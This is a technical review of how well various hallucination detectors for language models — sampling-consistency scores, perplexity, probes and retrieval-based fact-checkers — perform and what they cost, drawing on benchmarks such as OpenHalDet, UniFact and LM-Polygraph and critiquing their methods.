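### OpenHalDet's results

The benchmark has 17 datasets. Eight contain questions, and the rest cover summaries, answers based on retrieved documents, mathematics, science, code, tool calls and multilingual reading. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters answered all of them. Of the 16 monitors, three are black-box, five are gray-box and eight are white-box.

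The table gives AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B on five kinds of task, and for Qwen3-8B on the questions. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own answer. Self-evaluation prompts the model to judge whether its answer is correct and uses the probability of that verdict. PRISM is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect errors from the model's internal states.

| Monitor | Access | Questions | Mathematics | Science | Code | Tool calls | Questions, Qwen3-8B |
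|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Black-box | 0.685 | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.588 | 0.545 | 0.619 |
| SelfCheckGPT (BERTScore) | Black-box | 0.729 | 0.734 | 0.739 | 0.674 | 0.788 | 0.621 |
| SelfCheckGPT (NLI) | Black-box | 0.737 | 0.810 | 0.526 | 0.554 | 0.665 | 0.626 |
| Word overlap among samples | Black-box | 0.657 | 0.747 | 0.638 | 0.629 | 0.626 | 0.595 |
| Semantic entropy | Gray-box | 0.625 | 0.509 | 0.613 | 0.666 | 0.602 | 0.590 |
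| Self-evaluation | Gray-box | 0.716 | 0.798 | 0.659 | 0.687 | 0.629 | 0.769 |
| Perplexity | Gray-box | 0.760 | 0.783 | 0.645 | 0.638 | 0.832 | 0.666 |
| PRISM | White-box | 0.820 | 0.811 | 0.805 | 0.678 | 0.875 | 0.737 |

On Llama-3.1-8B's answers to questions, SelfCheckGPT scores 0.737, the highest of the monitors that need only text. Perplexity scores slightly higher without any extra samples, and PRISM, the best probe on these questions, reaches 0.820. PRISM's lead reflects its training as well as its access to internal states. Li and colleagues trained it on 60% of each dataset, so it had learned from labeled answers of the same kind, whereas SelfCheckGPT used none.

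Averaged over all 17 datasets, the best white-box monitor beats the best black-box monitor by about 0.06 on each of the two Llama models and by 0.13 on each of the two Qwen models. Comparing the best black-box and gray-box monitors is a fairer way to measure what users lose by having only text, because neither kind needs training. The best gray-box monitor leads by 0.01 on Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.09 on Qwen3-8B, but is slightly behind on Llama-3.2-3B.

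### How the order changes with the task and the model

No black-box monitor does well in every domain. The NLI version of SelfCheckGPT has the highest black-box score on mathematics but is close to chance on science. The BERTScore version does much better on science and also leads on code and tool calls. NLI models are trained mostly on pairs of ordinary sentences, which may explain why they perform poorly on theorems, programs and structured commands.

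The choice of model matters just as much. When the model changes from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen3-8B, the score on questions falls by 0.11 for SelfCheckGPT (NLI) and by 0.09 for perplexity, but rises by 0.05 for self-evaluation, which moves from fifth place in the table to first. A developer who chose perplexity based on the Llama results would have the wrong gray-box monitor for Qwen.

Li and colleagues conclude that comparing samples usually works better than asking a model for its confidence. Their averages clearly support this for the two Llama models, where stated confidence ranks last among the black-box monitors. The difference is small for the Qwen models, and on each of them stated confidence beats one of the three sampling methods.

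Their partial results for a larger model suggest the opposite. They ran seven of the datasets on Llama-3.3-70B, where stated confidence averages 0.707, compared with 0.685 for the 8B model on the same seven. Between the same two models, SelfCheckGPT falls from 0.737 to 0.672 with BERTScore and from 0.702 to 0.645 with NLI. Asking for confidence beats every black-box sampling method on the largest model in the benchmark. One large model is weak evidence of a trend, but it's a reason not to assume that the ranking from small models holds for larger ones.

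### Reversed scores and small tests

None of the more than 1,100 AUROCs in Li and colleagues' full results is below 0.50, which suggests that they reversed scores that ranked answers backwards. Their appendix makes this nearly certain. Before computing confidence intervals, they chose each score's direction from all the test answers, as they had done for the main results.

Reversal barely distorts scores on a large test. TriviaQA has 1,964 test answers for Llama-3.2-3B, and a monitor with no predictive value would average about 0.51 after reversal. HumanEval, a set of programming problems, has only 33 test answers. The reported values imply that 10 have one label and 23 have the other, so such a monitor would average about 0.59. SelfCheckGPT (NLI) scored 0.526 on HumanEval, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.76. Low scores in the table are therefore hard to interpret. For example,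 the 0.509 for semantic entropy on mathematics could come from a monitor that ranks answers slightly backwards.

Some of the tests behind the averages used few answers. All the AUROCs for Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA are multiples of 1/128, which is what 64 pairings of a fabricated answer with a correct one would produce if ties count as half. That many pairings would involve at most 65 answers, compared with 996 for Llama-3.2-3B on the same dataset. Self-evaluation scored 0.969 on this small test, which makes up an eighth of its average on questions. Without the test, that average drops from 0.769 to 0.740, still above perplexity's 0.686.

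### Whether five samples handicap semantic entropy

Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 in the *Nature* paper, which used ten samples per question. OpenHalDet uses five, and semantic entropy ranks last on questions among the monitors in the table for both models. Fewer samples give a coarser measure of how much the answers vary. If the method simply counts answers, five samples can produce only seven different entropy values.

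*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) also tested Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA. With ten samples, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.71 in OpenHalDet, while perplexity scored about 0.90 and 0.91 respectively. The number of samples may not explain the gap in semantic entropy, because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right five times out of five or wrong five times out of five. This removes the questions that the model answers correctly only some of the time, which are the hardest for a method that measures disagreement.

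The sample count also can't explain why semantic entropy did worse than SelfCheckGPT and word overlap, which used the same five samples. A likelier cause is that Li and colleagues' version of semantic entropy weights each sample in proportion to its likelihood under the model. If that likelihood covers the whole text, as the description suggests, one sample can get nearly all the weight. For example, two solutions to a mathematics problem with log-likelihoods of −20 and −30 would get weights in a ratio of about 22,000 to 1, so the entropy would be close to zero even if the solutions reached different results.

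This would fit the method's near-chance score on mathematics, where the answers are long, and Li, Magesh and Veeravalli's finding that counting samples works better than weighting them by probability. Li and colleagues didn't vary the number of samples or try the counting version, so their result is weak evidence against semantic entropy as a text-only user would run it.

### What the samples cost

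Li and colleagues also timed the monitors on Llama-3.2-3B, with up to 100 examples from each of four datasets. Per 100 examples, perplexity took 4.5 seconds, stated confidence 10.9 and self-evaluation 174. Word overlap took 435 seconds, SelfCheckGPT 441 or 444 depending on the version, and semantic entropy 444.

Generating the extra answers takes up nearly all of the sampling methods' running time, so replacing an NLI model with plain word overlap saves about 1% of the total. Using fewer samples, or reusing samples that the system already needs for another purpose, would save far more.

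In these runs, the BERTScore version of SelfCheckGPT had an AUROC of 0.792 and perplexity had 0.773, so a hundredfold increase in time raised AUROC by only 0.019. Someone who can't see the model's probabilities can't use perplexity and has to choose between stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.577 and about 3 extra tokens per answer, and sampling, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79 and 224 extra tokens. The AUROCs are rough because the timing runs used few test answers. The times also depend on the hardware, and the 5.1 seconds listed for SAR, a relative of semantic entropy that needs the same five samples, evidently leaves out the time spent sampling.

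### LM-Polygraph and graded quality

OpenHalDet labels every answer as right or wrong, which suits trivia better than translation. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, avoid such binary labels by using the prediction-rejection ratio, which is higher when a monitor rejects the worst outputs first. AUROC would require a cutoff between good and bad translations, and they argue that researchers have chosen such cutoffs arbitrarily. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), which introduced the software library, had already used this ratio to compare monitors on two small models.

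Papers from 2026 still report the ratio, including *Why Don't You Know?* and *ReDAct*, which studies when to pass a decision from a small model to a larger one.

Vashurin and colleagues tested three models, including GPT-4o-mini, as black boxes on four question-answering datasets. Sampling methods clearly beat stated confidence on CoQA and TriviaQA. Stated confidence did better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where one-letter answers give sampling methods almost nothing to compare. The three monitors with the best overall averages were all graph-based scores of the kind Lin, Trivedi and Sun proposed, with similarities computed by an NLI model.

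A separate analysis groups outputs from two small open models by length. The table gives the prediction-rejection ratio, where 0 is chance level, for four of the paper's seven length groups.

| Monitor | 1–2 characters | 7–24 | 86–138 | 211–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole output (gray-box) | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Semantic entropy (gray-box) | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
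| Number of meanings | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| Similarity degree, from entailment | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Similarity degree, from contradiction | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Word overlap among samples | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| P(True) (gray-box) | −0.05 | −0.51 | −0.37 | −0.03 |

Few monitors do better than output probability on very short answers, but it performs poorly on paragraphs. Similarity degree keeps most of its performance on longer outputs, but only if the NLI model is used to measure entailment. When the model is used to measure contradiction instead, the method loses most of its performance on the longest outputs, perhaps because two paragraphs can say different things without contradicting each other. Vashurin and colleagues also report negative scores unchanged, so readers can see that P(True) did worse than random. OpenHalDet would have shown those scores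 as positive.

The columns differ in task as well as output length. The shortest outputs come mostly from multiple-choice questions, and the longer ones from translation, summaries and mathematics. The quality measure may also favour NLI-based monitors, because it is mainly AlignScore, a trained model that judges whether one text supports another, much as those monitors do. On translation, NLI-based monitors are clearly best when AlignScore measures quality, but there is no clear winner with COMET, a metric designed for translation.

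The LM-Polygraph team isn't entirely neutral either. Two of its members had led the development of white-box methods that ranked near the top, but other researchers developed the winning black-box monitors.

### Long texts

Vashurin and colleagues excluded sampling methods from their test of individual claims because a second biography may not mention the same facts as the first. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tested this objection. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote biographies and descriptions of chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. Each model wrote an original of every text and then ten more versions. Gemini 2.5 Flash split the originals into claims and graded each against Wikipedia.

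The simplest claim-level monitor uses an NLI model to estimate the probability that each of the ten samples entails the claim, then averages the results. A graph-based monitor pools the claims from all the samples, links each claim to every text that entails it, and measures how central the claim is in that network. A third monitor, adapted from the long-text version of semantic entropy, turns each claim into a question and checks whether the model answers it consistently. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the five models and the approximate number of extra model calls for a text with 25 claims.

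| Monitor | Biographies | Science and geography | Extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim against whole samples | 0.724–0.794 | 0.669–0.718 | 11 |
| Graph of claims and samples | 0.727–0.800 | 0.664–0.716 | 31 |
| Question for each claim | 0.618–0.654 | 0.555–0.590 | 176 |

The simple check has the highest AUROC in only two of the ten combinations of model and dataset, but it is never more than 0.009 behind. It has the highest AUPRC in all ten. The comparison slightly favours the graph method, because the table reports the best of five graph measures in each case, whereas entailment was always the best version of the simple check. Entailment also beat the absence of contradiction, which agrees with the LM-Polygraph results on longer outputs.

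The question method fails because a question generated from a very small claim can have several correct answers. For example, from the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor", a model might produce the question "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" She is also a comedian, a writer and a presenter, so the model can give different answers that are all true. Farquhar and colleagues split text into larger pieces, which make better questions, and had more success. The result is therefore evidence against using the method on very small claims, not against their version of it.

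Sentences were harder to judge than claims, probably because a sentence held about five claims on average and one false claim can be hard to detect among four true ones. The best sentence-level AUROC was 0.716. Bouchard and colleagues also found that using more than five samples barely improved the sentence-level methods that compare the original response with the samples.

Removing the half of the claims scored as riskiest from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share of correct claims from 0.72 to about 0.90. The scores are less useful as probabilities, since few had a calibration error below 0.1.

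All the researchers worked at CVS Health when they did the study. The company's open-source toolkit includes every method they tested, and the winning version of the simple check is their own small change to an earlier method called LUQ. Still, they had no obvious reason to favour it over the other methods in the toolkit. A larger concern is that they picked the subjects with the longest Wikipedia articles for the science and geography set, so the results may not apply to obscure subjects, where models make more things up.

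### From short answers to long ones

Obeso and colleagues ran the same monitors on short and long answers from the same models, which allows a direct comparison. They mainly aimed to promote their own white-box probes and used the other methods as baselines. In long answers, they scored each entity, such as a name, date or citation. Semantic entropy's score on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.91 on TriviaQA to 0.72 on long factual answers, and perplexity's score fell from 0.90 to 0.76. On Llama-3.3-70B, both scores fell from 0.81 to 0.71.

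They also tested a black-box form of self-evaluation that asks the model whether a sentence it wrote contains a hallucination. Its AUROC reportedly fell from 0.81–0.89 on short answers to 0.58–0.68 on long ones. A developer who tested this method only on trivia would greatly overestimate how well it works on reports or medical advice.

Part of the drop comes from how the test sets were built. The short set is unusually easy because it contains only questions that the model consistently got right or consistently got wrong. The long answers were labeled by Claude Sonnet 4 with web search, and these labels are noisier. In a test with 904 errors planted in rewritten Wikipedia passages, the labeling process caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Noisy labels usually lower a monitor's measured AUROC, but they can't account for all of the difficulty, because the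 probes reached 0.85 to 0.90 on the same long answers. However, the probes were trained on labels from the same process and may have learned some of its biases.

### What the benchmarks leave out

None of these comparisons includes a retrieval-based monitor. OpenHalDet has a dataset of answers based on retrieved documents, but none of its monitors checks the answers against those documents. Vashurin and colleagues argue that outside sources are usually incomplete and that nobody could build a fact-checker for every task. Obeso and colleagues rule out FActScore and SAFE as too slow and expensive for monitoring a text while the model writes it. Both are reasons to want an alternative to retrieval, but they don't show how much less accurate that alternative is.

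The two studies of long texts couldn't easily have tested monitors that use retrieval, because they used retrieval to produce the labels. Bouchard and colleagues graded claims against Wikipedia articles, and Obeso and colleagues graded entities by web search. A monitor that consulted the same sources would repeat the grader's work and score well even where the grader was wrong. A fair comparison needs labels from elsewhere, such as from people with access to more evidence than the monitor has.

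The models tested also lag behind current ones. OpenHalDet's largest model is Llama-3.3-70B, which was tested on only seven datasets, and the strongest model in any of these studies is Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025. Stronger models make fewer errors on these questions, and their remaining errors may be different. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash reason before they answer, and the claim-level monitors worked about as well on them as on the other models. But Bouchard and colleagues didn't vary the amount of reasoning, so their results don't show whether more reasoning makes a model's errors more consistent and therefore harder to catch by sampling.

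## Direct comparisons of scoring and retrieval on the same outputs

Developers can't use benchmarks of score-based monitors to decide whether to spend money on repeated answers or on searches. They need a test in which score-based and retrieval-based monitors judge the same outputs, and such tests are rare. Su, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models*, attribute this to the datasets. Fact-checking collections such as FEVER, whose claims come from Wikipedia, consist of fixed sentences with labels. That is enough to test a retrieval-based monitor, but SelfCheckGPT also needs the model that wrote the sentence and the prompt it was answering, and FEVER claims have neither. A tester could turn the claim into a question and put it to another model, but disagreement would then measure that model's uncertainty,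 not that of the claim's author.

Stored model outputs only partly solve the problem, because they go out of date and nobody can use them to test monitors on a new model.

### How UniFact works

Su and colleagues' framework, UniFact, stores questions instead of claims. The model under test generates a new answer to each question while the program collects extra samples, token probabilities and internal states. An evaluator model, Qwen-2.5-32B, then labels the answer using the reference answer and supporting evidence. The monitors are given neither, so the retrieval-based ones must retrieve evidence from a copy of Wikipedia split into 21 million passages.

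After the researchers removed refusals, four undergraduates checked 1,602 of the evaluator's labels. They agreed with 97.4% of the 890 "hallucination" labels and 99.0% of the other 712, disputing about 30 in total. People who review an existing verdict may accept it too readily, but even several times as many errors as they found would not change the main results much.

The test used 500 questions from each of six sets. Questions in TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA require one fact, and PopQA's subjects range from famous to obscure. Questions in the other three sets require two facts. In "bridge" questions, one fact leads to the other, and in comparison questions, the model has to compare two things, such as the dates when two bands formed. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B answered in at most 30 tokens, and monitors that compare samples received five more answers per question.

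All four retrieval-based monitors use a keyword search that returns three passages of about 100 words. Two give the passages to Qwen-2.5-32B, which rates the answer from 0 to 1. The other two use BERT, a much smaller model, which Su and colleagues trained on the evaluator's labels for other questions. In each pair, one monitor searches with only the question, and the other searches with both the question and the answer.

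The table gives AUROC for every monitor that needs only text. Each cell shows Llama first and Qwen second.

| Monitor | Bridge | Comparison (2Wiki) | Comparison (HotpotQA) | Natural Questions | PopQA | TriviaQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, question answering | 0.48 / 0.54 | 0.68 / 0.63 | 0.68 / 0.64 | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.67 / 0.60 | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.66 / 0.62 |
| SelfCheckGPT, word counts | 0.36 / 0.43 | 0.33 / 0.56 | 0.42 / 0.54 | 0.66 / 0.60 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.71 / 0.65 | 0.52 / 0.57 |
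| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 0.41 / 0.53 | 0.42 / 0.56 | 0.62 / 0.67 | 0.76 / 0.68 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.77 / 0.69 | 0.59 / 0.63 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 0.51 / 0.57 | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.70 / 0.67 | 0.71 / 0.64 | 0.55 / 0.48 | 0.75 / 0.70 | 0.64 / 0.61 |
| Embedding similarity of samples | 0.51 / 0.53 | 0.67 / 0.59 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.56 / 0.55 | 0.75 / 0.74 | 0.65 / 0.64 |
| SINdex, a relative of semantic entropy | 0.40 / 0.50 | 0.53 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.65 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.32 / 0.43 | 0.66 / 0.71 | 0.53 / 0.59 |
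| Retrieval, Qwen-32B, question | 0.50 / 0.59 | 0.52 / 0.58 | 0.65 / 0.74 | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.51 / 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.60 / 0.68 |
| Retrieval, Qwen-32B, question and answer | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.57 / 0.59 | 0.66 / 0.77 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.49 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.81 | 0.62 / 0.68 |
| Retrieval, trained BERT, question | 0.65 / 0.49 | 0.76 / 0.64 | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.83 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.72 / 0.65 |
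| Retrieval, trained BERT, question and answer | 0.64 / 0.51 | 0.78 / 0.64 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.62 / 0.63 | 0.81 / 0.75 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.66 |

### Who wins depends on access and training

Su and colleagues conclude that neither family is better in general. In seven of the twelve combinations of model and question set, the highest AUROC came from one of the 13 monitors that use the model's own behaviour or internals. But in five of those seven, the best monitor needed token probabilities or internal states. When only text is available, retrieval has the highest AUROC in ten of the twelve combinations.

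Scoring's lead depends on the BERT classifiers, which had the advantage of being trained on the evaluator's own verdicts. Without them, scoring and retrieval each lead on six of the twelve sets, with scoring ahead on five of the six for Llama and retrieval ahead on five of the six for Qwen. This comparison is still biased towards scoring, because it sets the best of six scorers against the better of two retrieval-based monitors. A developer who had to choose one of each beforehand might take embedding similarity as the scorer and, for retrieval, the Qwen-32B checker that searches with both question and answer. Scoring would then lead by 0.04 on Llama and trail by 0.04 on Qwen.

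Retrieval may contribute little to the BERT classifiers' high scores on PopQA. PopQA builds its questions from templates, so a classifier that reads the question can learn which types of question a model usually gets wrong, without using the evidence. The untrained checker, given the same passages, performed at chance on Llama's answers.

The Qwen-32B checker has two possible advantages of its own. It is the same model as the evaluator, so it may make the same mistakes and have them counted as correct, though the human check suggests that such mistakes are few. It is also much larger than the models whose answers it checks, so it may have learned more of the answers in training. UniFact doesn't include a run of the checker without the passages, so we can't tell how much of its accuracy comes from searching.

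In Su and colleagues' averages for text-only monitors, scoring was more stable across models than retrieval, although they describe retrieval as the more stable family. Switching from Llama to Qwen changed every retrieval-based average by 0.06 to 0.08, and no scorer's average by more than 0.06.

Semantic entropy never scored above 0.56, in a version that Su and colleagues describe as using token-level entropy. This is another weak result from a test that the method's developers didn't run.

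### Whether the two families make the same mistakes

Two mediocre monitors can be useful together if they fail on different answers. Su and colleagues measured how often one monitor was right when another was wrong. The average was 50% for two monitors from the same family and 63% for one from each family. Two monitors with unrelated errors would produce roughly 63% if each were right about two-thirds of the time. Always choosing the correct monitor when the two disagree would raise accuracy over the better monitor by 14 percentage points for a pair from different families and by 10 to 12 points for a pair from the same family. These averages include monitors that need access to the model's internal states.

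Retrieval and scoring fail for different reasons in the paper's examples. Asked about the theme song of the television show *S.W.A.T.*, a model named the wrong composers. The checker accepted the answer when the search found nothing relevant, but rejected it when given a relevant passage. Scoring failed on a question about whether Awolnation or Foo Fighters formed first. The model correctly chose Foo Fighters, but it phrased its answers in many ways, and the monitor wrongly treated this variation as a sign of uncertainty.

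Su and colleagues then averaged the Qwen-32B checker's rating with a score based on token probabilities. This combination had an average AUROC of 0.73 on Qwen, up from 0.68 for the better of the two monitors alone. On Llama its average was 0.71, compared with 0.72 for the token score alone.

A more elaborate pipeline has the checker return one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or not enough information. The pipeline accepts either of the first two and uses the token score for the third. It averaged 0.79 on Llama and 0.73 on Qwen, and beat every individual monitor in seven of the twelve combinations, including only two of the six for Qwen.

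The fallback may not explain all of the improvement. On Llama's PopQA answers, the pipeline scored 0.81, compared with 0.49 for the checker's rating and 0.59 for the token score. Much of that improvement probably comes from the new three-way verdict format. The prompt for the 0-to-1 rating told the checker to treat anything missing from the passages as a hallucination, so every failed search on an obscure subject could produce a false alarm. Su and colleagues don't report how well the three-way verdict works without the fallback.

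Every combination UniFact tested needs token probabilities or internal states. A developer who can see only the model's text could use disagreement among samples as the fallback, but UniFact reports no result for that.

### Whether Wikipedia questions favour retrieval

UniFact's test seems to favour retrieval, because Wikipedia contains the answers to its questions and the retrieval-based monitors search Wikipedia. The monitors would not have this advantage on questions about last week's news or a company's contracts.

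However, an answer can be hard to find even when the collection contains it. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had an open model with 9 billion parameters check 293 claims. Some came from FEVER and its adversarial successor, and others from AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with evidence from the web. In one condition, the system searched small sets of passages that annotators had marked as relevant. In the other, it searched the full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages. With a single search, accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower on the full collections.

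On the Wikipedia data, the loss occurred on claims labelled as lacking enough evidence. The larger collection may therefore have led the system to give verdicts it should have withheld, rather than making evidence harder to find for claims it could have settled. Letting the model plan further searches didn't recover the loss. In the easy condition, this planning used two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain.

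Finding the evidence didn't guarantee a correct verdict. In the easy condition, the single-search system answered "not enough information" on 34 claims that were labelled true or false, even though it had retrieved the complete evidence for 33 of them. Of those 33, the model abstained on 15, and the program's validation rules overturned the model's verdict on the other 18.

Wikipedia questions may also help monitors that don't search, because language models are trained on Wikipedia. A search adds little if the checker can already answer the question without it.

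### Fact-checking without retrieval

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) tests the same model on the same claims with and without search results, a comparison that UniFact lacks. The model sees ten worked examples, writes a sentence or two of reasoning and labels the claim true or false. With retrieval, it also reads five snippets from Google. Both versions need only text, but they judge standalone claims, many of which other models or people wrote. The researchers therefore left out sampling methods, so their results don't show whether disagreement among answers helps detect hallucinations.

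The table gives AUROC without and then with search for three small models, and without search for GPT-4.1, a much larger model from 2025.

| Claims | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B | Phi-4-mini | GPT-4.1, no search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, model-written | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.64 / 0.76 | 0.63 / 0.78 | 0.85 |
| UHead, from long answers on popular subjects | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.67 / 0.75 | 0.60 / 0.71 | 0.87 |
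| WildHallucinations, from long answers on rare subjects | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.64 / 0.70 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.82 |
| AVeriTeC, human-written | 0.63 / 0.74 | 0.63 / 0.77 | 0.53 / 0.72 | 0.77 |
| X-Fact, human-written, 25 languages | 0.52 / 0.73 | 0.57 / 0.73 | 0.51 / 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Average of all nine datasets | 0.75 / 0.78 | 0.72 / 0.78 | 0.69 / 0.77 | 0.84 |

Searching changed AUROC by at most about 0.01 on the four datasets missing from the table, which consist mainly of simple statements about cities, companies and other general knowledge. The gain was largest on the human-written claims, where AUROC rose by at least 0.11 for all three models. On model-written claims, searching helped Ministral and Phi-4 but not Llama. Pavlíček and colleagues cite a similar result by Tian and others, in which a web-search agent improved verdicts on political claims but not on claims from FEVER.

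Both results suggest that Wikipedia questions understate how useful retrieval would be on claims from the news, provided the search covers the news. If the search collection doesn't contain the answer, UniFact's results overstate how useful retrieval would be.

The gains on human-written claims may be inflated. Fact-checkers had already published verdicts on many of these claims, and a Google search can return those verdicts. On X-Fact, the models also often refused to judge non-English claims without search results (up to 58% of cases), so part of the gain may come from fewer refusals.

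Model size mattered more than search on eight of the nine datasets, where GPT-4.1 without search beat Llama with search. X-Fact was the exception. This strengthens the suspicion that the success of UniFact's 32-billion-parameter checker comes partly from knowledge learned in training. Vazhentsev and colleagues didn't test GPT-4.1 with search, so how much retrieval helps a strong checker remains unknown.

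Their own method, INTRA, averaged 0.73 without search, but it needs the model's internal states. Of the methods that need only text, the stated verdict is the only one they tested without search.

### Why HalluScan reached the opposite ranking

HalluScan, the benchmark of 600 answers from four small models, also compared scoring and retrieval methods on the same outputs. Self-evaluation had the highest AUROC at 0.688, followed by self-consistency, which compares repeated answers, at 0.638. The retrieval pipeline came last at 0.454. Cherif advises developers to put resources into repeated answers rather than external verification systems.

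Those three figures mostly depend on how the monitors rank answers from different datasets against each other. They pool three datasets of 200 answers each, in which about 186, 148 and 5 answers were wrong. In 87% of the pairs that AUROC compares, the two answers come from different datasets. A program that recognized which dataset a question came from, and ignored the answer, would score 0.91, much higher than any of the six monitors.

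The results within each dataset are more informative. On TruthfulQA, self-evaluation scored 0.71, self-consistency 0.68 and the retrieval pipeline 0.62. On Natural Questions, the three methods scored 0.56, 0.64 and 0.61, in the same order. The retrieval figures use Cherif's reversed scores, and without the reversal both would be below 0.40. The science questions have too few errors to rank the methods.

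Cherif's significance tests, which also use the reversed scores, don't establish that self-evaluation or self-consistency beats the retrieval pipeline. Averaged over nine combinations of model and dataset, self-evaluation's AUROC was 0.025 higher than the pipeline's and self-consistency's was 0.083 higher, but the 95% confidence intervals for both differences include zero.

The pipeline seems to have malfunctioned. For each claim, it retrieves five passages and multiplies the probability that a passage supports the claim by the passage's relevance. It gave nearly every answer a risk of about 0.94, which means it found almost no support for the answers' claims. Yet 97.5% of the answers to the science questions were correct, so a working checker should have found support for many of them. Cherif calls the approach "fundamentally ineffective for compact model outputs", but the fault could equally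 lie in the search, the entailment model or the multiplication by relevance. UniFact's simpler checker, on larger models, didn't fail in this way.

All four models have between 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and Cherif warns that larger models may behave differently. The study supports the claim that a retrieval pipeline can fail completely more strongly than the claim that scoring is the better approach.

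### What each answer costs

For a short answer, retrieval can be faster than sampling. Vazhentsev and colleagues timed their methods on PopQA claims with Ministral-8B, and a verdict took 0.95 seconds per claim with search and 0.25 seconds without. In Li and colleagues' timing of OpenHalDet, generating and comparing five extra answers took over four seconds per answer, even with a smaller model. The hardware and output lengths differed, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

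The order reverses for long answers, because a retrieval-based monitor usually searches for each claim separately. At 0.95 seconds per claim, checking 25 claims one after another takes 24 seconds. Zhao and colleagues measured 7 minutes per biography for BAFE and 29 for SAFE, both of which search and reason more. For a text with 25 claims, Bouchard and colleagues' simplest sampling monitor needs about 11 extra model calls, plus comparisons by a small NLI model.

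Published figures for the resources a method needs sometimes leave out demanding steps. Cherif lists the retrieval pipeline as needing no passes through the language model, although the pipeline uses a language model to extract claims and must also search for evidence. Elsewhere in the paper, Cherif describes the pipeline as the most resource-intensive of the six methods.

Cherif also proposes a router that sends low-risk questions to an inexpensive NLI check and the rest to self-consistency or self-evaluation. It reportedly cuts costs by a factor of 1.7 with an AUROC of about 0.634. That AUROC is a projection, calculated by averaging the three methods' pooled scores, weighted by how many questions each would receive. The router never sends questions to retrieval.

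### Searching only when answers disagree

Another way to save money is to sample first and search only if the samples disagree. *Rowen* (2024) describes an early system that does this, retrieving evidence to correct an answer only when it detects a likely hallucination. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) reimplemented the method and reports that one version scores consistency across languages and across models, adds the two scores and searches if the total exceeds a threshold.

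If sampling costs s, a search costs r and the samples disagree on a share d of answers, the average cost is

cost = s + d × r

Sampling first takes less time than always searching only if s is less than (1 − d) × r, where s is the time for sampling, d is the share of answers that trigger a search, and r is the time for a search. If 30% of answers trigger a search, sampling must take less than 70% as long as a search. Sampling five extra answers may take too long for a single short claim but fall well within the limit for a monitor like SAFE, which makes five searches per claim. Asking for a verdict is faster than sampling. With Vazhentsev and colleagues' timings, asking for a verdict first and searching for 30% of claims would take 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.95, or about 0.54 seconds, instead of 0.95.

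The order of the steps also affects which errors the monitor catches. Suppose that samples disagree on 60% of wrong answers and 30% of correct ones, and that a search leads the monitor to reject 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the correct ones it checks. If the two steps err independently, searching only after disagreement gives a recall of 48% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, while always searching gives 80% and 10%. The first approach therefore suits a user who can't tolerate false alarms, but it misses errors that the model repeats across samples. UniFact's pipeline avoids this problem by searching first, but it has to search for every answer.

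The second step can also use another model instead of a search. *Verify when Uncertain* checks whether a model's answers agree with each other and uses a second model only in selected cases. This reduced computation by up to 28% while keeping 95% of the largest possible gain, but the developer needs labelled examples to set the thresholds.

Other systems retrieve more evidence when the checker is uncertain. *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking* (2026) builds on MiniCheck and consults trusted websites only when the documents at hand don't settle a claim. This step raised F1 by 4.7 points.

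*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) uses two signals to choose among four procedures. The first signal, certainty, is how strongly the model's token probabilities favour "true" over "false". The second is consistency. The model explains the claim once assuming it is true and once assuming it is false, and an NLI model measures how far the explanations contradict each other. For a claim about Australia's capital, a model that has learned the answer should mention Canberra in both explanations. If certainty is high and the explanations agree, the system gives a verdict without searching. If certainty is high but the explanations conflict, it searches for the disputed point. If certainty is low but the explanations agree, it first works out what information is missing. If certainty and consistency are both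 low, it runs a longer search in several rounds.

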